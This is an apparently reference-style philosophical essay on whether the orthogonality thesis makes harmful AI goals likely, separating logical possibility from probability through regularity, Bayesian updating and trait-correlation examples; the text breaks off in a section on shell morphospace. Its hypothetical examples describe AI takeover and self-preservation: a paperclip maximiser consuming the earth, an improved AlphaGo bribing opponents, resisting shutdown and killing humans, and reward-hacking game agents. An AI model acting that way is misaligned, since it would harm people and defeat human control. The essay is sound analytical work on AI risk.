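# Does the logical possibility of a value system make it likely to arise in AI?

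## What is claimed when people say an AI could have any values?

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary artificial intelligence with a single final goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an agent's final goals together make up its value system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) when discussing superintelligence, his term for an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The machine has no ill will toward people, but it turns the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories because it values nothing else.

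Whether a paperclip-maximizing machine could exist is a separate question from how likely somebody is to build one, but people often treat a confident yes to the first as an answer to the second. The example was never a forecast. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry on the thought experiment, explains that paperclips suit the example because nobody is likely to give a machine that goal and because they stir no feelings, as curing cancer or winning a war would. In the passage that introduced the paperclip machine, Bostrom also found nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose overriding goal is to serve humanity.

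### The orthogonality thesis

The general claim behind the example is called the orthogonality thesis, a name Bostrom introduced in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so almost any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any ...". Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and doesn't include good judgement about which ends are worth having. Bostrom illustrates the distinction with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Bostrom takes no side on whether this makes the man irrational, but the man may still be a superb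 planner.

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other. Each point stands for a logically possible artificial agent, meaning one whose description contains no contradiction. He allows for a few gaps. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Apart from such exceptions, every combination of intelligence and motivation is logically possible. The graph doesn't show how many agents of each kind anyone will build, or how often a given way of making AI would produce a given kind of agent. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings.

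He was arguing against the assumption that a sufficiently clever machine would also be good. He concludes that the thesis suggests nobody can "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will necessarily share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence, humility or scientific curiosity. The word "necessarily" matters because one possible counterexample is enough to refute the belief that high intelligence guarantees goodness. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong targeted the same assumption. In a note at the head of his early draft, *General purpose intelligence*, he describes it as the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and all would be well. He would count the paper a success if it made people who think so argue for their view instead of treating it as the default.

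The published version, Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient, or to impress people who want it to be less efficient, will not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it became intelligent in the first place. Armstrong therefore sets aside every goal that refers to the agent's own intelligence. He also sets aside goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or one that the agent needs twenty years to consult. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. This is a claim about which states are possible, and he does not try to show that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent develops.

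His case for existence starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI. But suppose a similar agent, with unlimited resources and some goal G, had to design a machine that could run in the real world and would pursue G. The best design it found would be an intelligent real-world agent with goal G, and the argument doesn't require the designer itself to exist. Anyone who denies the thesis for G has to hold that even this designer must fail, and that a human society working on the problem for a million years must fail too. The argument shifts the burden of proof more than it settles the question, since someone might still find a reason why no efficient machine with goal G exists, though for most goals there is no obvious candidate.

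Armstrong is more guarded about the agents that people could actually build, and he does not claim to prove the thesis for them. The rival view he spends most effort on is convergence, the claim that all human-designed superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. His arguments make this look very unlikely, but they don't address the weaker claim that most would. He also remarks that the first advanced AIs will come from a specific team using specific methods, and that this team will probably aim at a narrow target in the space of goals. For designers, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning not to count on intelligence to supply good goals.

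Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that for any goal that some amount of computing could serve, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or specially complicated. The entry supports the strong form with an example. If aliens offered a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning, so wanting them should add no difficulty.

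Even the strong form concerns only how hard an agent's thinking would be. Arbital explicitly leaves out whether a researcher would want to build the agent. The thesis also doesn't cover every architecture. For example, a design that can care only about its own sensory input would be hard to convert into one that cares about making diamonds. The entry also allows for an "ultraweak" version, in which the space of possible minds is so large that some of them surely want paperclips. By the same reasoning, some of them surely believe that two and two make five, and those minds might be feeble or unlikely ever to occur.

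In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish strong from weak differently. They find "can freely vary" ambiguous. On their weak version, almost every pairing of intelligence and goal is stable in some environment; on their strong version, almost every pairing is stable in every environment. They reject the strong version because an AI among powerful rivals might rewrite its own goals so that others would trust its promises. So "the strong orthogonality thesis" means different things in different papers, and it is not a claim about frequency in either of these two papers.

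### What "possible" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* notes that claims about what "can" or "must" happen may be based on many different things, such as technological limits, practical obstacles, the law, the rules of chess, or the known facts. Four questions about the values of AI systems are worth separating.

Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction. The usual evidence for this is that a person can imagine it in some detail without finding a contradiction, as is easy to do with Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Something is physically possible only if the laws of nature and the supply of matter also permit it. AIXI is logically consistent but physically impossible. A third kind of possibility is what engineers could build on purpose, which depends on what they know how to do. A paperclip maximiser might be physically possible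 even if nobody knows how to reliably give an AI that goal, or any other.

The remaining question is which values present training methods tend to produce, and the answer is a matter of degree. These values may differ from those engineers could build on purpose, because training may accidentally produce a goal that nobody would know how to install. *Orthogonality*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, a supplement to a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes clear that the orthogonality thesis does not address this question. Any method of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instil than others. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the standard training procedure favours strange and unintended preferences, but they present that as a separate argument. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* contains a consideration on the other side: developers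 first train today's models on a vast amount of human writing, so the models acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape what the models want. The orthogonality thesis does not support either of these claims about what training tends to produce, and it could still be true if either were false.

The word "could" covers all of these claims, which is how the questions get confused. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* illustrates the ambiguity with the statement that Aristotle might not have been a philosopher. This is true if it means that he might have taken up another trade, but false, for anyone who knows his books, if it means that the evidence leaves open whether he was a philosopher. Similarly, "a superintelligence could have the sole goal of making paperclips" may mean that the description is consistent,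 or that, for all anyone knows, the first superintelligence will have that goal. Neither meaning implies the other. For example, a person who has not done the calculation may say that a particular distant digit of pi could be a seven, when in fact it is a four and could not have been anything else.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom makes one claim about which minds are possible and another about what may happen. He first writes that a paperclip-making superintelligence "seems perfectly possible", in a passage on how unlike human minds artificial ones may be. Some pages later, he writes that one "could result" if well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system. There is no fallacy in this, because the later claim names a cause. But that claim needs evidence about programmers and their mistakes, which the consistency of the idea does not provide.

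A claim about what may happen invites a number, and the number can be of two sorts. Credence is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1. Chance is the objective probability that a given process yields a given outcome, for instance that a particular training method yields an AI with harmful goals. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer is 90 per cent confident that a method produces harmful goals once in a thousand runs, and 10 per cent confident that it does so in three runs out of ten. Her credence that the next run will turn out badly should be

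0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309,

or about 3 per cent. The chance itself is not 3 per cent on either hypothesis. It is 0.001 or 0.3, and she could learn which by studying the method. The possibility of an AI with harmful goals is common ground between the two hypotheses, so it cannot help her choose. Even if everything possible deserves some probability above zero, a principle philosophers call regularity, the size of the number remains open.

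### Three readings of one thesis

People who cite the orthogonality thesis have at least three claims in mind. On the possibility reading, almost every pairing of intelligence and goals can exist. A bolder claim is that there is a substantial probability that advanced AI will have goals harmful to people. The independence reading is bolder in another direction: an agent's intelligence tells us nothing about which goals it is likely to have. In symbols, for every level of intelligence *I* and every goal *G*,

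P(*G* | *I*) = P(*G*),

which means that learning how intelligent an agent is leaves the probability of each goal where it was.

The possibility reading can hold even when the independence reading fails. Suppose there are a thousand highly intelligent systems, of which 999 are benevolent and one wants paperclips, and a thousand dim ones divided evenly between the two goals. Every pairing exists, so the possibility reading holds for these goals. The independence reading fails because the probability of benevolence is 0.999 among the intelligent systems and 0.5 among the dim ones. If 990 systems in each group were benevolent instead, the independence reading would hold too, but only one system in a hundred would be dangerous. Concluding that disaster is likely therefore requires a further premise about how common harmful goals are. Some writers try to supply it with a counting argument, in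 which they infer that harmful goals are more probable because more of them are possible.

The founding papers contain wording that encourages the stronger readings. Bostrom defines the thesis in terms of possible agents, but goes on to write of "the independence of intelligence and final goals". Armstrong uses similar language in his abstract, and he opens by listing scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, to suggest that intelligence does not strongly affect ethics. That is a loose observation about how traits occur together in an actual population, which is an odd way to open a paper about which agents can exist. Later he defends the claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what goals an agent could have. He probably means that it rules out very few goals, but a reader could easily take him to mean that it leaves all goals about equally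 likely.

The name is confusing. In geometry, orthogonal lines meet at right angles, but in statistics people commonly use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and neither paper shows that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. Plotting two quantities on perpendicular axes does not make them uncorrelated. On a plot of people's heights and weights, for example, the points slope upwards because taller people tend to be heavier. Goals also have no natural order from low to high, so it is unclear what a correlation between intelligence and goals would mean until someone picks a scale, such as how far each goal favours human welfare.

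In 2022 a critic of this usage ran two informal online polls on how people understood the thesis. In one, 14 of 16 respondents said it implied no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. Someone then pointed out that "no relationship" might mean only that neither strictly implies the other. In the other poll, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility, but an early commenter had already called the absence of a statistical relationship "clearly false", which may have put people off that answer. The critic guessed that between 20 and 80 per cent of those who knew the thesis in the effective altruism movement, a community much concerned with AI risk, held the independence reading. The polls drew only 29 answers in all and the majority view changed with the wording, so even that wide range is little more than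 an impression, and the polls are better evidence that the question is hard to ask clearly.

The published literature divides in much the same way. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) takes the thesis to be that an arbitrarily intelligent system can have arbitrary final goals "without contradiction". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also reads it modestly, as saying that nothing guarantees a very capable system will care about human welfare. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) states it as a claim about what an agent could pursue "in theory", then dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Its reason is that evolved organisms learn what they need in order to survive and flourish. If that is right, it counts against the independence reading, at least for organisms, but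 it does not make a paperclip maximiser contradictory.

The gap between possibility and likelihood matters most when the orthogonality thesis serves as a premise. Müller and Cannon describe the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's existence as resting on the claims that AI may reach a superintelligent level at which people lose control, and that any level of intelligence can go along with any goal. Because these premises concern only what "may" or "can" happen, they don't establish how likely the threat is. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends the orthogonality thesis but grants that it is, strictly speaking, compatible with a superintelligence being very likely, though not certain, to have morally appropriate goals. *The Obliqueness Thesis* attributes the problem to the phrase "could in principle", since an agent may exist in the mathematical sense for every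 combination of intelligence and goal even though some combinations are far more natural and likely than others.

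## Does being possible settle how probable something is?

Inferring that something will probably happen because it could happen is an old mistake with a Latin name, *possibiliter ergo probabiliter* ("possibly, therefore probably"). People rarely state the inference outright. In arguments about AI, writers tend to make it over several pages, first establishing that a superintelligence could have some terrible goal and later treating that goal as something to expect.

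Probability theory shows how wide the gap is between being possible and being probable. It starts from a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities and treats a claim as the set of possibilities in which it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives three axioms: no claim has a negative probability, the whole list has probability 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. A contradiction is true in none of the possibilities, so it has probability 0.

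A contingent claim, such as "the first superintelligence will want only paperclips", is true in some possibilities and false in others. For any number *p* between 0 and 1, we can assign probability *p* to one possibility in which the claim is true, 1 − *p* to one in which it is false, and 0 to all the others. This assignment obeys all three axioms and gives the claim probability *p*. Since *p* could be one in a billion or 0.999, the axioms and the fact that the claim is possible do not determine its probability.

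The axioms of probability limit how probable one claim can be relative to another. For example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips cannot be more probable than one that is indifferent to human welfare, because the first is a case of the second. But the axioms allow both to be very probable or very improbable.

### Regularity

Regularity is the one principle that connects possibility to probability. It requires a credence above zero in anything possible. The rationale is that a contingent claim deserves more credence than a contradiction because it is true in at least some cases, while a contradiction is true in none.

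John Kemeny and Abner Shimony defended regularity in 1955 with an argument about betting. Suppose Ann is completely certain that no AI will ever want only paperclips. She should consider £100 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if she is right. But if she buys it, the most she can do is get her money back, and she loses it all if she is wrong. Accepting such a bet is a milder fault than accepting bets that guarantee a loss, which is the usual sign of incoherent credences, and it is debatable how bad it is.

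David Lewis and Brian Skyrms argued from learning. On the standard view, a person who learns some evidence *E* should replace her credence in a claim *A* with

P(*A* | *E*) = P(*A* and *E*) / P(*E*).

If P(*A*) is zero, the top of the fraction is zero whatever *E* is. Lewis complained that someone who gives *A* zero probability would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, answers that the fraction need not define conditional probability. Suppose someone spreads her credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from 0 to 1. Her credence that the bias is exactly 0.5 is then zero, but she can still sensibly give heads a probability of one half on the supposition that the coin is fair. If conditional credences like this one are basic, evidence that itself had probability zero can raise a hypothesis's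 probability above zero, so she need not be stubborn in the way Lewis describes.

Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* also reviews direct counterexamples, several of them due to Alan Hájek. It is logically possible that you do not exist, but nobody would call you irrational for being certain that you do. An omniscient being would be certain of countless things that might have been otherwise. These two cases are problems for Shimony's version, which concerns logical possibility, and for Lewis's, which seems to concern metaphysical possibility, roughly how things could really have been. They do not affect Robert Stalnaker's version, which covers only what a person's knowledge leaves open.

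The difference matters for AI because the orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, while Stalnaker's version is about what someone can rule out. AIXI involves no contradiction, but anyone who knows that it needs unlimited computing power can rule out meeting one. On Stalnaker's version, getting from the thesis to even a small credence requires the extra premise that no one can rule out an agent that could exist. Easwaran calls such premises transmodal connections.

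The even spread over coin biases is a counterexample, since it seems coherent. Lewis and Skyrms replied that "the coin is exactly fair" should get an infinitesimal credence, one greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The mathematician Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s that a consistent number system can contain such quantities.

In 2007 Timothy Williamson argued that a possible event can have probability zero even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed. In his example, a fair coin is tossed once a second for ever, and *x* is the probability that every toss lands heads. The first toss must land heads, which has probability ½, and so must every later toss. But the later tosses are also an endless series of fair tosses, so the probability that they all land heads should also be *x*. Hence *x* = ½*x*, which makes *x* zero, although an endless run of heads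 is possible. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson’s coin-flipping argument*, disputes the step that treats the two runs as having the same structure. If they differ, the run with one more toss can have half the infinitesimal probability of the other, and neither probability has to be zero.

The dispute is still open. Hájek, in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, rejects regularity as a norm of rationality altogether. Others hold a weaker, comparative principle that a person should regard a contingent claim as more probable than a contradiction even when both have probability zero.

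For claims about AI, the debate over regularity matters less than it may seem, because even if the principle is correct, it requires only a credence above zero. One in a trillion would satisfy it. The principle preserves the ability to learn from evidence. Someone who gives a hypothesis one chance in a million, and then sees evidence a million times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, ends up at about one half. Someone who starts at zero and updates by the ratio formula for conditional probability stays at zero. Almost all of the first person's final credence comes from the evidence, and regularity only ensures that they start above zero.

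### How many goals can be probable at once?

A rule that assigns every possible outcome some fixed minimum probability above zero cannot work in general. If *n* + 1 mutually exclusive outcomes each had a probability of at least 1/*n*, the probability that one of them occurs would be at least (*n* + 1)/*n*, which is more than 1. So at most *n* mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability of 1/*n* or more.

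At most twenty mutually exclusive value systems can each have a probability of 5 per cent or more, and the orthogonality thesis implies that far more than twenty are possible. Being possible is therefore not enough to make a value system 5 per cent likely. Lowering the figure to 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent raises the limit to 100 or 10,000 value systems, but the thesis allows more than that too.

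The proof extends to infinite collections. Any outcome with a positive probability has a probability of at least 1/*n* for some whole number *n*. So we can list the outcomes with probability 1 (at most one), then add those with probability at least ½ (at most two), then those with at least ⅓, and so on. Each stage adds a finite number, and every outcome with a positive probability is listed at some stage. The outcomes with positive probability are therefore countable, meaning that a single list, possibly endless, can include them all.

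Suppose an agent cares about both paperclips and human comfort, and gives paperclips some exact weight between 0 and 1. Each weight makes a different value system, and there are uncountably many weights, meaning that no list, even an infinite one, could include them all. If probabilities are ordinary real numbers, all but countably many of these value systems must have probability zero, whatever a person believes about AI. The only way to avoid this is to allow infinitesimal probabilities.

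This result needs two qualifications. First, a digital machine with a finite memory can't store an arbitrary real number, and there are only countably many finite programs. Regularity is easy to satisfy over a countable list, since we can give the first value system a probability of ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛, and so on. Second, a group of outcomes can be probable even if each member has probability zero. Someone who spreads her credence evenly over the possible biases of a coin gives zero to each exact bias but 0.2 to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Similarly, "some goal that is harmful to people" could be very probable even if no particular harmful goal is. Its probability then depends on how much weight the group as a whole deserves, and the principle of indifference, which treats all possibilities as equally probable, is a contested way to determine that.

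### When learning that something is possible changes the odds

Possibility does make a difference to someone who had doubted it. Let *V* be the claim that the first superintelligence will be indifferent to human welfare. Whatever happens must be possible, so

P(*V*) = P(*V* is possible) × P(*V* given that it is possible).

The full formula has a second term, for the case in which *V* is impossible, but that term is always zero.

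Suppose a philosopher thinks great intelligence may necessarily bring goodness. She is 60 per cent confident that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, and thinks that if it is, there is a 10 per cent probability that the first superintelligence will be indifferent. Her credence in *V* is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Then a colleague gives her a convincing proof that an indifferent superintelligence is possible. If she learns nothing else from the proof, the first factor becomes 1 and her credence rises to 0.1.

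That is an increase of two thirds, which could well justify spending more on precautions, but she still thinks *V* is nine times more likely to be false than true. A philosopher who had been 99 per cent sure that *V* was impossible would see a much larger proportional increase, from 0.001 to the same 0.1. A proof of possibility cannot raise credence in *V* above the second factor. If she had thought that an indifferent superintelligence would be a one-in-a-million outcome even if it were possible, the proof would have taken her from 0.6 in a million to one in a million.

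In the simple Bayesian account of evidence, evidence "confirms" a hypothesis if it raises its probability by any amount, whereas in everyday English a confirmed report is one that people can rely on. Buying a lottery ticket confirms, in the technical sense, that you will win the jackpot, since people without tickets have no chance. A proof of the orthogonality thesis can similarly confirm that AI will have harmful goals without making that outcome likely.

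The example faces a technical objection that philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience. The axioms require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in all the possibilities on the list. If the description of an indifferent superintelligence is consistent, then on the usual view its consistency is itself a necessary truth, like a truth of arithmetic. An ideal reasoner would have been certain of it from the start, so she could never have had a credence of 0.6 and would have learned nothing from the proof.

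People are sometimes right to change their minds just by thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Einstein in 1915. Astronomers had known for at least fifty years that Mercury's orbit shifted in a way that Newton's theory did not predict. Einstein worked out that his new theory of general relativity entailed the shift, and he became more confident in the theory without making a new observation. An account of rationality on which this is irrational is too strict for human beings, and the philosopher's move from 0.06 to 0.1 seems equally sensible.

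Still, the proof that *V* is possible only corrected a doubt of hers that a better reasoner would not have had. Unlike Einstein's calculation, which connected his theory to a fact about Mercury, it did not connect *V* to any fact about AI systems, their designers or their training. Readers who never believed that intelligence guarantees goodness have no such doubt to correct, so the orthogonality thesis should not raise the probability they give to harmful goals.

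### Must a superintelligence be moral?

The doubt is serious, however, and does not depend on naive optimism. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treats it as one of four challenges to the standard theory of what a superintelligence would want, and judges the criticisms "far from conclusive". The argument needs three premises. The first, moral realism, is that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. The second is that a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them. The third, moral internalism, is that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. Together they seem to imply that a superintelligence would know what is right and be motivated to do it.

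Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both, but Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true overlap is probably smaller. The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that it is true, but these figures make the argument hard to dismiss out of hand.

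Many internalists hold only a weaker view, that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh it. A superintelligence might not meet that condition, or might want something else more. Dung therefore grants the strong version for the sake of argument and attacks the inference. His example is an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers about duty but feels no pull to do any of it. Strong internalists can accept that such a professor could exist, but they say she uses moral words without their full meaning and doesn't sincerely judge that she ought to act. Likewise, if a machine announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies that it made no genuine moral judgement. Such a machine is still possible, which is why Dung calls this result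 "not comforting".

A defender of the argument could reply that an agent incapable of genuine moral judgement isn't fully intelligent. Dung answers that, on the internalists' own accounts, the amoralist fails to make genuine moral judgements because it lacks the motivation, not because its intellect is deficient. That seems right if intelligence means skill at prediction and planning, as it does in Bostrom's thesis. If it means grasping every truth, including moral truths, the question becomes whether anyone will build something intelligent in that sense.

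Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the usual argument for existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction, uses two notions of intelligence. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have, but to a greater degree. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. A general intelligence could also reflect on its goals, as people do, and might revise them.

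Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories, such a machine works out that it could win by bribing its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it never considers that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, because a machine that can think beyond the game to the risk of being turned off should also be able to ask whether the game is worth winning.

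Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. If its goal were to make paperclips, it could also consider whether ecosystems matter more, but it would have to judge by its current goal, the only standard it has. It would therefore ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and the answer is usually to keep its current goal.

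Dung makes the related point that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from motivation, so it allows for a machine that understands morality superbly but has no wish to act on it. One objection is that people do change their deepest aims. Dung suggests that a final goal may be more like a basic human drive, such as the need for food or air, which people do not reason themselves out of. He also points to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some results. Engineers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they specify, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because it earned points. He leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. Applying this to final goals also requires assuming that a system's final goal matches the reward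 that trained it.

These replies show that reflection need not lead to morality, but they are weaker as proof that it never must. Häggström admits that his own reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal like making paperclips. The combination of realism, knowable moral truth and internalism would rule out such a goal. He is sceptical of that combination but recommends giving it a probability strictly between zero and one. He adds that it is unclear how to assign probabilities to such a claim, which no experiment could settle.

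Häggström therefore concludes that the possibility of a necessarily moral superintelligence lowers the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero. He adds that by "not zero" he does not mean "very small", and he estimates the probability at around 10 per cent over the next hundred years. He takes his reasons for that figure from a book-length treatment of AI, because the argument about orthogonality could not have supplied it.

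He raises two complications that the philosopher with her 60 per cent would have to consider. First, a moral superintelligence might not be safe. If the true morality were to maximise pleasure, the machine might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Second, he credits Armstrong with the idea that there is a middle ground between "almost any goal" and "only the moral one". An agent that revises its goals may settle on one of a limited number of stable end points, and its starting point may determine which one it reaches. In that case, few of the many value systems an agent could hold for a while would last.

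### What imagining a paperclip maximiser shows

Whether picturing a paperclip maximiser shows that one is possible depends on what picturing involves. *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, distinguishes several kinds of conceivability. A claim is negatively conceivable if reasoning alone cannot rule it out, and positively conceivable if someone can form a coherent conception of its being true. In either sense, a claim may be conceivable only at first sight, or ideally, which means that its conceivability would survive perfect reasoning. A flying pig is conceivable at first sight and almost certainly ideally too.

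Something can seem conceivable and still be impossible. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Someone who has just heard of it will see no contradiction in either the conjecture or its denial, yet one of them is impossible. When a contradiction could be hard to find, being able to conceive of something is therefore weak evidence that it is possible. People who think that superintelligence entails morality believe there is such a contradiction in the idea of a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Being able to picture the machine does not refute them, because they expect it to be easy to picture.

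Stephen Yablo proposed a stricter test, on which a person may judge something possible if she can imagine a world that she takes to make it true. Peter van Inwagen objected that nobody can fill in far-fetched scenarios in the relevant detail. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* defends a version of Yablo's test, partly because van Inwagen's objection would also threaten everyday judgements of possibility. Still, the objection is fair when applied to the paperclip maximiser, because people usually picture an earth covered in factories and rarely picture how the machine reasons or what keeps its goal fixed while everything else about it improves. Armstrong's argument, in which an ideal designer sets out to build an intelligent machine with a given goal, is better evidence than this picture because it at least describes a way such a machine could come to exist.

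One critic of the orthogonality thesis, who gives it about even odds of being true, argues that being able to imagine a mind doesn't make it likely to arise. We can imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything but believes evolution never happened as easily as we can imagine a highly intelligent being with a pointless goal. A few clever people are even somewhat like the first being. But nobody would predict that a real machine of enormous general intelligence would reject evolution, since the abilities that make it good at everything else would lead it to the evidence. The critic therefore asks what the process of making a mind far beyond any human one would produce, and whether that mind would notice that some things aren't worth doing.

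Comparing a paperclip-making superintelligence to a creationist one assumes that better reasoning tends to correct bad goals, as it does false beliefs. Häggström and Dung both reject that assumption. Even if they are right, the two systems are about equally easy to imagine, so ease of imagining can't explain why one would be less likely than the other.

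## What do other combinations of traits show?

Nobody can check which goals superintelligences tend to have, because none exist yet. In other domains, people can see both which combinations of traits are possible and which ones occur. Palaeontologists can draw shells that no animal ever grew and compare them with the fossils, and breeders can select animals for one trait and watch what happens to the rest. Such cases can test a pattern of reasoning, though they can't show what an AI will want. The pattern is to infer how often a combination occurs from the fact that it is possible, or that most of the possibilities are like it. If this inference gives wrong answers about shells, it needs further support when applied to AI.

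### What two percentages leave open

Suppose 10 per cent of a population has trait A and 50 per cent has trait B. In a population of 1,000, that makes 100 people with A and 500 with B. All of the 100 could be among the 500, or none of them could, so the share of people with both traits may be anything from 0 to 10 per cent. For any two traits, the limits are

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

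The upper limit holds because people with both traits belong to each group, so they can't outnumber the smaller group. The lower limit is above zero only when the traits are so common that they must overlap. If 80 per cent of people have one trait and 70 per cent have the other, at least 50 per cent have both. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. If A and B were independent, the share with both would be 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, but the two percentages don't determine whether they are.

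A proof that every combination occurs would show that some people have both traits, some only A, some only B and some neither. In the population of 1,000, anywhere from 1 to 99 of the 100 people with A could then also have B, so the proof would rule out only 0 and 100 per cent. If A is great intelligence and B is concern for human welfare, the orthogonality thesis provides even less information than this proof, because a combination that is possible might never occur.

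The same is true of traits that come in degrees. Suppose someone scores a population of agents for intelligence and for benevolence, and each score follows the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that fits human height fairly well. The correlation between the scores, written ρ, measures how closely they go together, from −1 through 0 to 1. On the standard joint model, with both scores in standard deviations from the average, the density of agents with intelligence *x* and benevolence *y* is

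f(*x*, *y*) = 1 / (2π√(1 − ρ²)) × exp(−(*x*² − 2ρ*xy* + *y*²) / (2(1 − ρ²))).

An exponential is never zero, so every combination of intelligence and benevolence has a density above zero for any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. Some combinations are empty only when the correlation is exactly −1 or 1, because all the agents then fall on a straight line. So if we know that every combination is possible, we can conclude only that the correlation isn't perfect.

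The correlation makes a great difference to what one should expect. Take agents whose intelligence is two standard deviations above average, higher than that of about 98 per cent of the population. On this model their benevolence follows a normal distribution with mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ², which gives these results:

| Correlation between intelligence and benevolence | Share of these intelligent agents with below-average benevolence |
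|---|---|
| −0.9 | 99.998% |
| −0.5 | 88% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.002% (about 1 in 55,000) |

We can't tell from a list of striking individuals which row we are in. The scientists Armstrong lists at the start of his paper include Robert Oppenheimer on the political left and John von Neumann on the right. In ethics, they range from Darwin, through the "amoral" rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners.

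Such examples prove that a brilliant person can be cruel. But estimating a correlation would require knowing how common cruelty is among scientists and among everyone else, and a list that runs from Darwin to Ishii is a selection of extreme cases. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the model above implies that a world of eight billion people would contain several hundred who were more than two standard deviations above average in intelligence and below average in benevolence, far more than the thirteen scientists Armstrong names. He also says that many other scientists were entirely conventional for their time, which suggests that their society shaped their ethics, whatever effect their intelligence had.

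### Shells that no animal grew

Coiled shells make a better test, because one can draw the whole range of possible shapes. In the 1960s the American palaeontologist David Raup did this with an analogue computer and an oscilloscope. He described a shell by four features: the shape of the curve that generates it, how fast that curve expands, how much successive turns overlap, and where the curve lies relative to the axis of coiling. *Morphospace, Responsibility and The Ethics of Form* quotes his assumption that the features are independent and "that all combinations of the four are possible", which amounts to an orthogonality thesis for shells.

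Raup (1966), in *Geometric analysis of shell coiling; general problems*, found that most of the space is empty. Brachiopods, bivalves, snails and cephalopods occupy separate regions, which together make up a fairly small part of it. *Morphospaces, the Possible, and the Actual* points out that if evolution had been free to explore the space for millions of years, we would expect species to fill it more or less evenly.

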